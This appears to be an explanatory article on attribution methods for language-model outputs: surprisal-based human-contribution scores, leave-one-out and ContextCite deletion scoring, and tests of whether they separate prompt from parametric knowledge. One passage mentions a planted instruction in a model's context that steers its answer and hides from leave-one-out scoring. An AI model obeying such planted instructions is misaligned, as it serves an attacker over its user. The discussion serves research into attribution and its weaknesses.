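# Can attribution methods separate what the user supplied from what the model contributed in an AI output?

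## What it means for part of an output to come from the user

A person gives a generative language model a question, a document or a draft, and the model returns an answer, a summary or a revision. The output mixes what the person supplied with what the model learned in training, and nothing in the text marks which is which. Attribution means tracing an output back to its sources. Some attribution methods delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Others inspect the model's internal activity, search for the training examples behind an answer, plant a hidden signal in the model's choice of words, or compare the output with a log of the input.

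Whether any of these methods can separate the user's part from the model's depends on what "the user's part" means, and the phrase has several meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested models on a case that distinguishes these meanings. They took 2,000 published poems and had models polish each full poem, write a new one from a short summary of it, or write one from its title alone. The poems averaged 208 words, the summaries 48 and the titles fewer than four. The middle of this range is harder to judge than the ends, which Xie and colleagues regard as fairly clear. In their view, someone who has a model polish a text is still its author, while a short prompt that yields a long text reflects little of the user's own conception.

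Suppose a woman has written a poem called "Plot 14". Her father grew leeks on a community garden plot for thirty years, the city sold the land for a parking lot, and when she went back she found one leek coming up through the gravel. She can give a model the whole poem to polish, the story in three sentences, or only the title.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Everything it reads before it answers is its context. What it learned in training sits in its weights, a very large set of numbers that stay fixed while it writes. From the context and the weights together the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Cohen-Wang,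 Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write one step of the process as

rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where C is the supplied material, Q is the question, and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the response so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens gives the probability of the whole response.

The weights have no separate term in this formula because they define p, the function that turns a context into probabilities. Suppose the model is writing from the woman's summary and has reached the words "one green blade in the". It might give "gravel" a probability of 0.55 (an invented figure). The word is likely both because her summary contains it and because the weights encode English grammar, which favors a noun here. The model produces a single probability that doesn't show how much came from each.

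Chance and feedback also complicate attribution. Xie and colleagues generated five outputs for every input, at a setting that allows variety. At such a setting, the same request can produce "gravel" on one run and "asphalt" on the next, even though the user's text and the model's weights have not changed. Feedback occurs because once the model has written "leek" in its first line, that word is part of the context for every later line. If someone then deletes "leek" from the summary and measures the probability of line ten with lines one to nine held in place, the measured effect may be small, because line one still contains the word.

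### What the context holds besides the user's text

In a commercial product, the context can differ greatly from what the user typed. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as all the tokens present when the model generates, and lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history among its components.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sorts the messages in a conversation by role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. Users may not know that the system and developer messages exist. Some models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and users see at most a summary of it. These details come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI has revised it since, including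 in an update of October 29, 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

The role label "user" is weak evidence of who wrote something. The 2025 specification says the role covers input from end users but is also a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers could also submit messages under the assistant's name that no model had generated. A method that credits the user with everything under the user label will therefore sometimes credit the wrong party.

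A user's text can also drop out or change form before the model responds. According to the same specification, ChatGPT loses some of a conversation's content when it grows too long, and the user may not know which parts remain available to the model. Anthropic describes a technique called compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. If the woman pastes her poem early in a long session, the model may answer her last request using its own paraphrase of the poem, so her ideas could reach the output through sentences she didn't write.

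### Four senses of "comes from the user"

In the simplest sense, part of an output comes from the user if it consists of words she typed. A polished version of "Plot 14" keeps most of her words, which can be found by comparing it with the draft. A poem written from the summary keeps only a few of her nouns. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical signal in the model's choice of tokens, also concerns wording. Wording is a crude measure of the user's contribution because it credits her for words like "the" and "was" but gives her no credit for a line of hers that the model completely rephrased.

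A second sense is causal. The output contains a word because of something in the user's text, without which the model would have written something else. This sense covers much more than wording. Given only the title "Plot 14", a model could well write about a cemetery. The title would then be a cause of every headstone in the poem, although the woman never had graves in mind. Her instruction to write a poem also causes the line breaks.

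The user's text can also support the output, meaning that it gives grounds for what the output states, whether or not the model relied on it. Her summary supports a line about thirty years of digging but not one about two sons. Support matters most for factual answers, where a reader wants to check a claim against the document it is supposedly based on.

Last, the user may have supplied the information or the idea, regardless of who chose the words. When the model writes from the summary, the woman has supplied the story even though the model wrote nearly all the sentences. Supplying information requires more than supporting a statement. A user who pastes in an encyclopedia article on France has supported the answer "Paris" but probably given the model no information it lacked.

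A poem's wording can come mostly from the model while its content comes mostly from the user. Copyright law is concerned more with expression than with ideas, and liability law is concerned with causes, so a figure for the user's share in one sense can be irrelevant when a court asks about another.

### Contributive and corroborative attribution

The standard names for the causal sense and for support are contributive and corroborative attribution. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed that two fields were using the word "attribution" in different senses. People who build systems that cite sources meant finding a document that backs up the output, while people who study training data meant finding the examples that made the model produce it.

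Worledge and colleagues use the term "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support an output. They give three tests for whether a source corroborates a piece of output: the words match exactly, the output is a valid paraphrase of the source, or the output follows logically from the source. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

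Contributive attribution is a causal claim about a particular model. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data by asking how the output would differ if the model had been trained without the source. The difference can be in how probable the model finds the original output, which is what most existing methods measure, or in the content of its answer. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source from the training data changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed to the content. If it changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute to the content, even though the probability of the original wording may have shifted considerably.

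In an appendix, they extend the idea from training data to the context by asking a simpler counterfactual question, what the model would have written without a given passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built their work on that question and call the task context attribution, in which a method scores each piece of the context by how much it contributed to the output. They also show why corroborative and contributive methods can give different results. If a model misreads a fact in a document and makes a false statement, a corroborative method may return nothing because nothing in the document supports the statement, while a contributive method would identify the misread fact.

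Both mismatches can happen with "Plot 14". Suppose the model reads her sentence saying that the city sold the land for a parking lot, and writes that the father used to park there. Her sentence caused the line but does not support it. Or suppose she gives only the title, the model happens to write about a father's spade, and she later finds an old draft with the same image. The draft corroborates the line but cannot have contributed to it, because the model never read it. Showing that the model took something from the user requires contributive evidence, which a textual match alone does not provide, however close it is.

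A contributive claim also depends on how the context is divided. Unlike a set of retrieved documents, a prompt often has no natural boundaries, and Worledge and colleagues note that someone then has to mark the pieces by hand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, though their definition allows anything from a word to a document. The choice of unit can change the result. If two sentences of the summary both mention the leek, deleting only one may change the poem very little, while deleting both changes it.

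### Why causal shares need not add up

The two leek sentences are a small instance of a general problem, which the table illustrates with invented figures. In the first case, a user asks for the capital of France and attaches a document that names it, but the model could also answer from parametric knowledge, which is knowledge it can produce from its weights without being given it in the context. In the second case, a user asks for a translation of a private note. The translation requires both the note, which is available only in the context, and the ability to translate, which is available only in the weights.

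| What the model has | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of the correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| User's text and the relevant knowledge | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| User's text only | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| The relevant knowledge only | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the "Paris" example, the document and the model's knowledge together raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.99, a gain of 0.97. Removing only the document lowers it to 0.97, a loss of 0.02, and removing only the knowledge lowers it to 0.95, a loss of 0.04. These losses make each source look unimportant and account for only 0.06 of the gain, because either source can keep the probability high without the other.

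*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes the same effect with a practical example. A user supplies documentation stating that a certain command works in version 1 of a programming library, and the model answers accordingly. If the model already knew this, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores near zero, as an irrelevant passage would. The paper distinguishes whether the text of a passage contributed from whether the knowledge in it did. It also separates two tests that a single score does not distinguish. A passage is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if the answer succeeds with it and little else. In the "Paris" case, both sources are sufficient and neither is necessary.

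The translation example shows the opposite pattern, because both the note and the ability to translate are necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing either one lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.02. That drop of 0.88 is the whole gain, so each source seems responsible for 100 percent of the result, and their shares add up to 200 percent.

Information theory calls these patterns redundant, unique and synergistic information. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) illustrates them with two witnesses to a theft. Both report that the thief is a man, which is redundant information. Only one noticed the glasses and only the other noticed the striped shirt, so each also has unique information. The thief can be identified only by combining the two accounts, which is synergy. The "Paris" case is almost pure redundancy, and the translation is pure synergy. However, according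 to *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), knowing the total information that two sources carry about a result is not enough to determine how much is unique, redundant or synergistic, and the redundant part has proved hard to define and compute.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a widely used way to make the shares add up. It adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each source its average gain. With two sources there are two orders. If the document comes first, it raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95, a gain of 0.93. If it comes second, it adds only 0.02. The average is 0.475. The model's knowledge adds 0.95 when it comes first and 0.04 when it comes second, which averages 0.495. The two values sum to 0.97, the total gain from adding both sources.

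Averaging over orders gives the user's document 49 percent of the credit and the model's knowledge 51, but the choice to average is a decision about fairness, and other decisions are defensible. If the user should get credit for whatever her document was enough to establish, the document is counted first and gets 96 percent of the gain. If she should get credit only for what the model could not have done alone, it is counted second and gets 2 percent. All three figures come from the same four probabilities, and no further experiment on the model would settle which one to use. The Shapley value also obscures the difference between the two cases. For the translation it gives each source 0.44, an even split, nearly the same as for "Paris", although deleting the user's text ruins the translation and leaves "Paris" almost untouched.

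The four probabilities are harder to obtain than the table suggests. Anyone with access to the prompt can delete a document, but this does not remove what the model learned, and the row "user's text only" requires a model that can read about French geography without knowing any. A model's use of its parametric knowledge also changes with the context. Cheng and colleagues (2024), whose results appear in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), asked six models questions that the models could answer unaided, but placed a passage before each question. In more than 60 percent of cases the models disregarded the answer they had learned, even when the passage was irrelevant. But Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models also often ignore the supplied context, since it can conflict with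 what they learned in training. A model's behavior without the document therefore does not necessarily show what its knowledge was contributing when the document was present.

A statement such as "the user contributed 49 percent" needs a convention as well as a measurement. The convention has to specify which sense of contribution is meant, what counts as one source, and how to assign credit for an effect that either source could have produced alone or that required both.

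## How much of the output the whole prompt accounts for

Xie and colleagues adopt one such convention for the whole prompt. They credit the user according to how much her input helps a model predict the finished text, and they express that credit as a single number.

### Surprisal with and without the prompt

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token that had a probability of one half carries 1 bit and a token that had a probability of one eighth carries 3. Because the probabilities of a text's tokens multiply, their surprisals add up. For an output y and a user's input x, Xie and colleagues define

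I(y) = −log p(y)

I(y | x) = −log p(y | x)

human contribution = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

I(y) is the surprisal of the output y under a model that is not given the input x, and I(y | x) is its surprisal under the same model when x is given. To compute them, software runs the output through the model with and without the input in front, and records the probability the model assigns to each output token.

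Suppose one stanza of the polished "Plot 14" carries 300 bits without the woman's draft and 60 bits with it. The draft removes 240 bits, so her contribution is 240/300, or 0.8. Xie and colleagues use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits), but the ratio is the same.

The word "gravel" had a probability of 0.55 when the model worked from her summary, or 0.86 bits of surprisal. If its probability without the summary were 0.02, or 5.64 bits, the summary removes 4.78 bits. The word "the" just before it might go from 1 bit to 0.9, so grammatical words count for very little. She can still get credit for a line the model rephrased if her version made the new wording easier to predict.

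### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested 2,000 paper abstracts, 2,000 news articles and 2,000 patents in much the same way as the poems described earlier, which make up a quarter of the test material. For these texts, they added a type of prompt that gave only the subject. Scores fell as the prompt supplied less of the original. Human judges then compared 1,500 pairs of outputs, and their choice of which had more human contribution matched the measure's ranking in 95.93 percent of cases.

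That agreement figure is weak evidence that the measure's definition of contribution is right. Xie and colleagues showed the judges that definition and chose pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the close calls. The agreement shows that people who accept the definition rank clear cases the same way.

The order seems solid. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) rebuilt the measure and scored 30 news items with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Polished drafts averaged 0.85, articles written from a summary 0.71, from a title 0.54 and from a subject 0.49, and 23 of the 30 items followed the order strictly. But a request that names only a subject still scores about halfway up the scale. The requests also fixed the genre, the length and the opening word, so even a sparse one gave the model a good deal of information about the text. The scores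 are better suited to ranking texts than to measuring what fraction of an article came from the user.

Xie and colleagues also scored real conversations, rating an editing session 92.86 percent human and a creative writing session 16.14 percent. Each figure comes from a single example, so neither describes editing or creative writing in general.

Companies that sell access to a model often hide its probabilities, so Xie and colleagues compute the score with a stand-in model in those cases. But Amin and colleagues say that scores from different models are not on a common scale, so a 0.7 from one model family need not mean the same as a 0.7 from another.

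An instructor who has only a student's essay cannot compute I(y | x) at all. For that situation Xie and colleagues offer a variant that never sees the prompt. It assumes that a model would plausibly write a text only if the text's surprisal, given the prompt, stayed below a certain amount per token. Whatever surprisal exceeds the allowance must have come from the prompt, which gives a minimum for the human contribution:

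minimum contribution = 1 − allowance / average surprisal per token

For Llama 3.1 8B, the allowance is 0.55 nats, so a text averaging 2 nats per token would score about 0.73. Xie and colleagues report 92.87 percent agreement for this variant.

An appendix reports attempts to inflate the score with prompts that, for example, told the model to use rare words or imitate a human style. The measure held up well, partly because such instructions tell the model how to write without giving it anything specific to copy.

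### What the ratio leaves to the model

If the woman's contribution to the stanza is 0.8, the other 0.2 is I(y | x) divided by I(y), the share of the stanza's surprise that remains after the model is given her draft. It reflects the choices that the draft left open and the software settled by a random draw, so it does not measure the model's contribution. As in the formula for generating text, no term represents the model's knowledge.

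In the translation example from the previous section, the user's note raised the probability of the correct translation from 0.02 to 0.90. This cut the translation's surprisal from 5.64 bits to 0.15, so the ratio is 0.97. The user would get 97 percent of the credit for the translation even without knowing a word of the target language. In effect, the measure adds the prompt last, after the model's knowledge is already in place, so the prompt gets the credit for anything that requires both.

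Suppose a user types "Recite the Gettysburg Address" and the model does so. The user chose the speech but supplied none of its sentences. The model has them in its weights. When *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined one model's continuation of the address, the most influential training text it found contained the speech itself.

Models can be nearly certain of text they have memorized. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* and followed its predictions for the rest. The model's average uncertainty about the next token was 0.11 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 99 percent for the right token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) lists an exact quotation from a 1962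 speech by Malcolm X among the passages that models had strongly memorized. The same tests did not find such high probabilities for four books published after the models' release. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that memorization can be so strong that common ways of choosing tokens will reproduce a text every time.

How much the ratio overstates the user's contribution depends on how the surprisal is distributed across the output. Without the request, the opening "Four score and seven" is unlikely, but after those words the rest of the speech is easy to predict. Suppose the opening has 25 bits of surprisal and the remaining 300 tokens have 0.1 bits each, for a total of 55 (all these figures are invented). The request cuts the opening to 1 bit. If it also cuts the rest to 0.02 bits per token, the total falls to 7 and the user's contribution is 0.87. If it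 leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls to 31 and the contribution is 0.44. Both scores are far too high for someone who contributed a four-word request.

The ratio doesn't show how small the totals are. Amin and colleagues put fluent model-written prose at about one nat per token, so 300 tokens of new writing would carry around 430 bits, compared with 55 for the speech. Publishing I(y) next to the ratio would at least make it easy to suspect a recitation.

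The variant that never sees the prompt errs in the other direction. It would give a memorized speech a low score whether the model recited it or a person typed it out, which is right only in the first case. AI-text detectors that rely on predictability have the same weakness. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) tested one on 11 famous texts, and it classified three as machine-written, including the US Constitution.

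Xie and colleagues warn that informational contribution is not originality. A user who pastes in someone else's story supplies plenty of information without inventing any of it. Legal authorship is a separate question, and Amin and colleagues cite the U.S. Copyright Office's conclusion that merely providing prompts does not make a user the author.

### Credit for copied codes

Amin and colleagues found a way to inflate the score without using memorized text. They took a request to write a news article from a title, added eight random codes unrelated to the news, such as "PX-7A9-A11", and told the model to include them in the article. On the 30 items that had reproduced the usual order, adding the codes raised the average score by 20 points out of 100, compared with 17 points for supplying a summary instead of a title.

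In a further test to isolate the cause, Amin and colleagues attached the codes to a finished article and scored the identical text under different prompts. Across seven models, with 300 news items per model, the text scored 32 to 51 points higher on average when the prompt contained the codes than when it left them out, and the score rose for every article. A prompt with different codes of the same form produced part of this gain, and the remaining 16 to 29 points depended on the codes matching exactly.

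Amin and colleagues show that a text's score is always an average of its parts' scores, weighted by each part's share of the text's total surprisal. In their example, the body of an article carries 400 nats and scores 0.40, and a string of codes carries 100 nats and scores 0.95 because the prompt contains the codes. The whole text scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. Random codes are very hard to guess without the prompt but very easy to copy from it, so a few of them can outweigh many sentences. They add nothing to the score when the prompt is a full draft to be polished, because the draft already makes nearly all of the output predictable.

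The user did supply the codes, so a measure of information should arguably count them. Amin and colleagues accept this for anyone who defines contribution as every bit the prompt provides, and they note that in a laboratory protocol a code may be what matters most. For a news story, that definition has little to do with what an editor or a teacher wants to know. The attack is also easy to notice, and a subtler version that required two particular words raised the score by only about 3 points. Users are unlikely to raise the score much by accidental wording, but names, figures and quotations in an ordinary prompt will raise it in the same way as the codes.

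Another defect of the measure is that it gives one total and does not show which words came from the user and which from the model. The weighted average partly fixes this, because anyone who can compute the score can also break it down by sentence or word. In "Plot 14", the first "leek" would get a high score and later ones almost nothing, since the first is by then part of the context. The breakdown shows where in the output the prompt helped, but not which sentence of the prompt helped. Finding that out requires removing passages from the prompt one at a time.

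### Later measures

Several newer measures work at the level of words. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) compares the prompt with the output for similarity of meaning and labels the output words that also occur in the prompt. If a user asked a model to recite a speech, this method would credit her only with the few words of it she had typed. However, the measure's rank correlation with human judgments was moderate, at 0.52, and its word labels miss paraphrases.

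*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the finished text alone which words an AI edited and how heavily. Its detector was trained on human drafts paired with AI-edited versions. Given one edited and one unedited word, it ranks the edited one higher about 88 percent of the time. This is useful for a poem that the user wrote and an AI polished, but of little use for one that an AI wrote from the user's summary, because the detector doesn't take the prompt as input. In one of the paper's two training setups, every word of a fully generated text counts as edited at maximum strength, however much of the story came from the user.

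*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gives a separate figure for the model, which the ratio lacks. It varies the prompt, the model and the random draws, and measures how much of the variation in the outputs each explains. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variation in originality, and the choice of model explained 41 percent. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4 percent. These are averages over many outputs, so they cannot show how much of a single output came from the prompt or the model. The figure for the model also reflects only differences between models. If every model recited the Gettysburg Address perfectly, the choice of model would explain none of the variation, even though all the words came from the models.

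A method that separates deciding what to make from making it handles the recited speech most easily. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to read a conversation log, list the requirements for the result, and trace who introduced or prompted each one. In 638 real conversations, the models in the conversations accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping but 96 to 99 percent of the execution. Under this method, a user who asks for the address sets the goal and the model produces the words. The method does not score the wording of the output, and it depends on the judgment of the models that read the log, although manual checks found them over 90 percent accurate.

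Even a complete log of the conversation does not show where the user's messages came from. Amin and colleagues compare a person who develops an argument and asks a model to polish it with a person who has another model write both the argument and the request, then pastes them in. The two conversations can be identical. If the user's true contribution is 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second, a method that uses only the conversation must give both the same score, which will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. A better model would not reduce that worst-case error, though a method could still be accurate on average where pasting is rare.

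Whose text is on record matters even when no one is being deceptive. Amin and colleagues had models write articles containing the random codes, then scored each article against the full prompt and against the request without the codes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same articles averaged 0.85 with the full prompt and 0.15 without the codes. A company that logs everything its model receives and a teacher who sees only what the student typed could reach opposite conclusions about the same article.

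## Removing pieces of the input and measuring the change

To find which parts of a prompt helped produce a response, or a phrase within it, researchers delete parts of the prompt and measure how much less likely the model is to write the same text.

### Leave-one-out scoring

The simplest version deletes one piece at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a piece sᵢ as

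score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the response, Q is the request and C is the supplied text. As with surprisal, software runs the existing response through the model, once with the full text and once for each deletion, so a document of 100 sentences takes 101 runs.

Suppose the woman asks for a poem called "Plot 14" and supplies three sentences:

1. My father grew leeks on a community garden plot for thirty years.
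2. The city sold the land for a parking lot.
3. When I went back, I found one leek coming up through the gravel.

The table shows invented probabilities for the word "leek" in the poem. It leaves out sentence 2 because that sentence has no effect on the word's probability.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "leek" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Only 1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Only 3 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
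| Neither | 0.01 | −4.60 |

Deleting sentence 1 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, which gives a score of 0.12 in natural logarithms. Sentence 3 also scores 0.12, and sentence 2 scores 0. But deleting sentences 1 and 3 together gives a score of 4.50, almost twenty times the sum of their separate scores. Each separate score understates the sentence's importance because the other sentence is still in the input, as happened with the document and the model's knowledge in the "Paris" example.

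This kind of masking can also hide an attack. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the release date of a television series. The context contains a genuine announcement of the date and a planted instruction to output the same date. Either is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out gives both a low score.

The request itself is hard to score by removing it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting the question disrupts the answer no matter what evidence remains, so the question can be assigned nearly all the credit. Liu and colleagues keep the request fixed and score only the supplied text. This is sensible for comparing documents, but it leaves out the request, which the user also wrote.

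### Random deletions and a fitted line

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, copes better with repeated information because it deletes many sentences at once. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Run the original response through the model with only those sentences, and record its probability p.
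3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
4. Repeat with other random subsets, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit the equation log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was deleted. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This suits the problem because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 runs instead of the 99 that leave-one-out would have needed.

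The woman's three sentences have only eight subsets, so we can run the model on all of them. If we ignore the small effect of the penalty, a sentence's weight is its average effect on the log-odds. Sentence 1 adds 0.81 when sentence 3 is present and 5.98 when it is absent, for an average of 3.40. Sentence 3 gets the same weight, and sentence 2 gets zero.

ContextCite therefore finds the two sentences that leave-one-out nearly missed. Its fit is still imperfect because a straight line cannot represent two sentences that substitute for each other. When only one leek sentence is kept, the fitted line predicts a probability of 0.52, but the true probability is 0.80.

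### Cheaper and finer versions

AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores. It reuses computations for the text before a deletion. It can also test whole paragraphs first, then examine sentences only in the paragraphs that matter, or replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family. Together, these shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster.

Liu and colleagues found that scores from a model with 8 billion parameters (learned weights) had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. But using the small model's scores in place of the large model's could understate what the large model contributed, because a small model usually knows less and may depend on a document that the large model didn't need.

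TracLLM is designed for long contexts. To find the K most important pieces of text, it divides the text into groups, scores them, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits those again, until each group holds a single piece. It also modifies Shapley values by averaging only a piece's largest effects, because an average over all combinations would dilute the effect of a piece that matters only alongside another. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps a model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the text also says that Bob is taller than Charlie.

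*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens, such as a date or part of a name. For every token in the supplied text, it stores a numerical representation of the preceding words. For each token in the response, it finds the stored positions with the most similar preceding words and checks whether the same token came next. It then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among those positions. The tokens must match exactly, so a user who wrote "automobile" would get no credit for the model's "car".

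*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of computation needed to score very long prompts. Instead of deleting pieces of text, its algorithm reduces how much the model can draw on each piece by an adjustable amount. It adjusts all the pieces at once in random combinations, measures how the response's log-probability changes, and uses those changes to estimate the effect of deleting each piece on its own.

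The number of model evaluations needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. This guarantee assumes that the model is stable, which roughly means that complicated interactions among the dials have little effect. Liaw and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, no algorithm can reach the same accuracy with substantially fewer evaluations. However, each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run, and their experiment used only one question and twelve short passages.

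### How researchers grade the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests of attribution quality that have become common. One is the top-k log-probability drop, which is how much the response's log-probability falls after deleting the k highest-scoring pieces. A larger drop means the method found pieces that mattered more. In the "leek" example, the drop is 0.12 for k = 1 and 4.50 for k = 2.

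The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of many deletions. Researchers delete random sets of pieces and, for each set, add up the scores of the pieces that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response after each deletion. It is 1 if the sums rank all the deletions correctly and about 0 if they are unrelated to the probabilities.

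Neither test checks whether the model could have produced the output without the user. Suppose the woman publishes "Plot 14" and a later model learns it in training. Given only the title, the later model gives "leek" a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.01, while the other probabilities in the table stay the same.

The leave-one-out scores are still 0.12, so they cannot distinguish a model that needed her sentences from one that had already learned the poem. ContextCite's weights fall from 3.40 to 0.47. Its LDS is 1 for both models, because "leek" is still most likely when both sentences are included and least likely when neither is.

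A low ContextCite score is also ambiguous. When a model summarized a news story about the arrest of a betting company's director, the top sentence scored 34.3. When it answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, the top sentence in a long article scored 0.039. The model may have already known Askin's party, or the article may have mentioned it so often that no single sentence mattered.

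### A test with controlled knowledge

To test whether such scores can show what a model had already learned, researchers need to know what its weights contain. Companies rarely publish their training data, so Trinh and colleagues added the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned (further trained) three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on a collection of cybersecurity documents and held back a separate collection from training.

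The fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with no documents in the prompt from 42.2 to 76.6 percent, and the smaller Qwen model's from 53.8 to 96.8 percent.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions. Each comes with three passages from the training collection and three from the held-out one. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped select relevant passages and joined all six into one readable document, with markers showing where each passage began.

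Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. These methods produce scores rather than source labels, so the researchers added rules to convert the scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labeled a passage as information from the context if it had at least one sixth of the total positive score, and as information from the weights otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared a passage's score with the model's ability to produce the response without any passages.

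The best result was 0.52, meaning that TokenShapley labeled 52 percent of the passages correctly on Llama. Guessing would get 50 percent.

Trinh and colleagues also compared how each method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. They measured agreement on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and the top positions count most. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the least consistent methods did hardly better than chance.

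On three standard datasets of questions and news summaries, ContextCite nevertheless had an LDS of 0.77 to 0.97. TokenShapley, which had the highest source-separation result, had an LDS of only 0.11 to 0.56. The LDS figures come from different texts than the cybersecurity test, so they don't show success and failure on the same items. But they fit the "leek" example, where a method can predict the effects of deletions well without identifying the source of the information.

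The reason is that deleting a passage does not delete what the weights already encode. Both terms of the leave-one-out formula use the same weights to compute p, so their difference cannot isolate the weights' contribution. A passage can therefore look irrelevant when the weights already encode its content, as in the programming-library example.

After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downward, as this explanation predicts. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. It removes entries from a table of stored positions and never reruns the model on a shorter prompt, so its failure needs a somewhat different explanation. Its scores reflect how similarly the model represents two stretches of text, which need not depend on where the model learned the information.

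### What the labels record

Fine-tuning is only a stand-in for the original training. A model may store a fact differently when the fact appeared thousands of times in varied wordings than when the model learned it in a few passes through a small collection. Trinh and colleagues suggest repeating the test with other fine-tuning methods.

The models may also have learned some of the held-out material from their original training data, which is not public. For the source test, Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the original model got wrong without passages and the fine-tuned model got right. This reduces the problem, but a model can have learned the facts in a passage and still get a question about them wrong.

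The labeling rules are also crude. Suppose one held-out passage affects the answer and the other five passages do not. A perfect measurement would give that passage all the credit, but the one-sixth rule would then wrongly assign the other two held-out passages to the weights, so only four of the six labels would be right, a score of 0.67. Better cutoffs probably would not have helped much, though. Trinh and colleagues tried every possible cutoff for the two 8B models, and performance was still near chance.

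A more serious limitation is that each label records where knowledge was stored, not which copy the model used. The fine-tuned model could answer every question in the source test without any of the six passages. The correct label was "weights" even if the model read the answer from a passage it had seen in training, and "context" even if it ignored a held-out passage. A method that perfectly identified the copy the model used could therefore score badly.

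The same problem affects the ranking test. If fine-tuning made the model rely less on some passages, a causal score should change, but Trinh and colleagues treat a changed ranking as a fault because the passages still support the same answer. Their study is strong evidence that removal scores do not show what the weights contain, but weaker evidence about whether the scores can detect which source the model used.

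### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use the passages they are given, without fine-tuning. They had models answer questions from five retrieved passages, then replaced a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. They classified answers with the false value as coming from the passages and answers with the original value as coming from memory. Across Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers they could classify came from memory.

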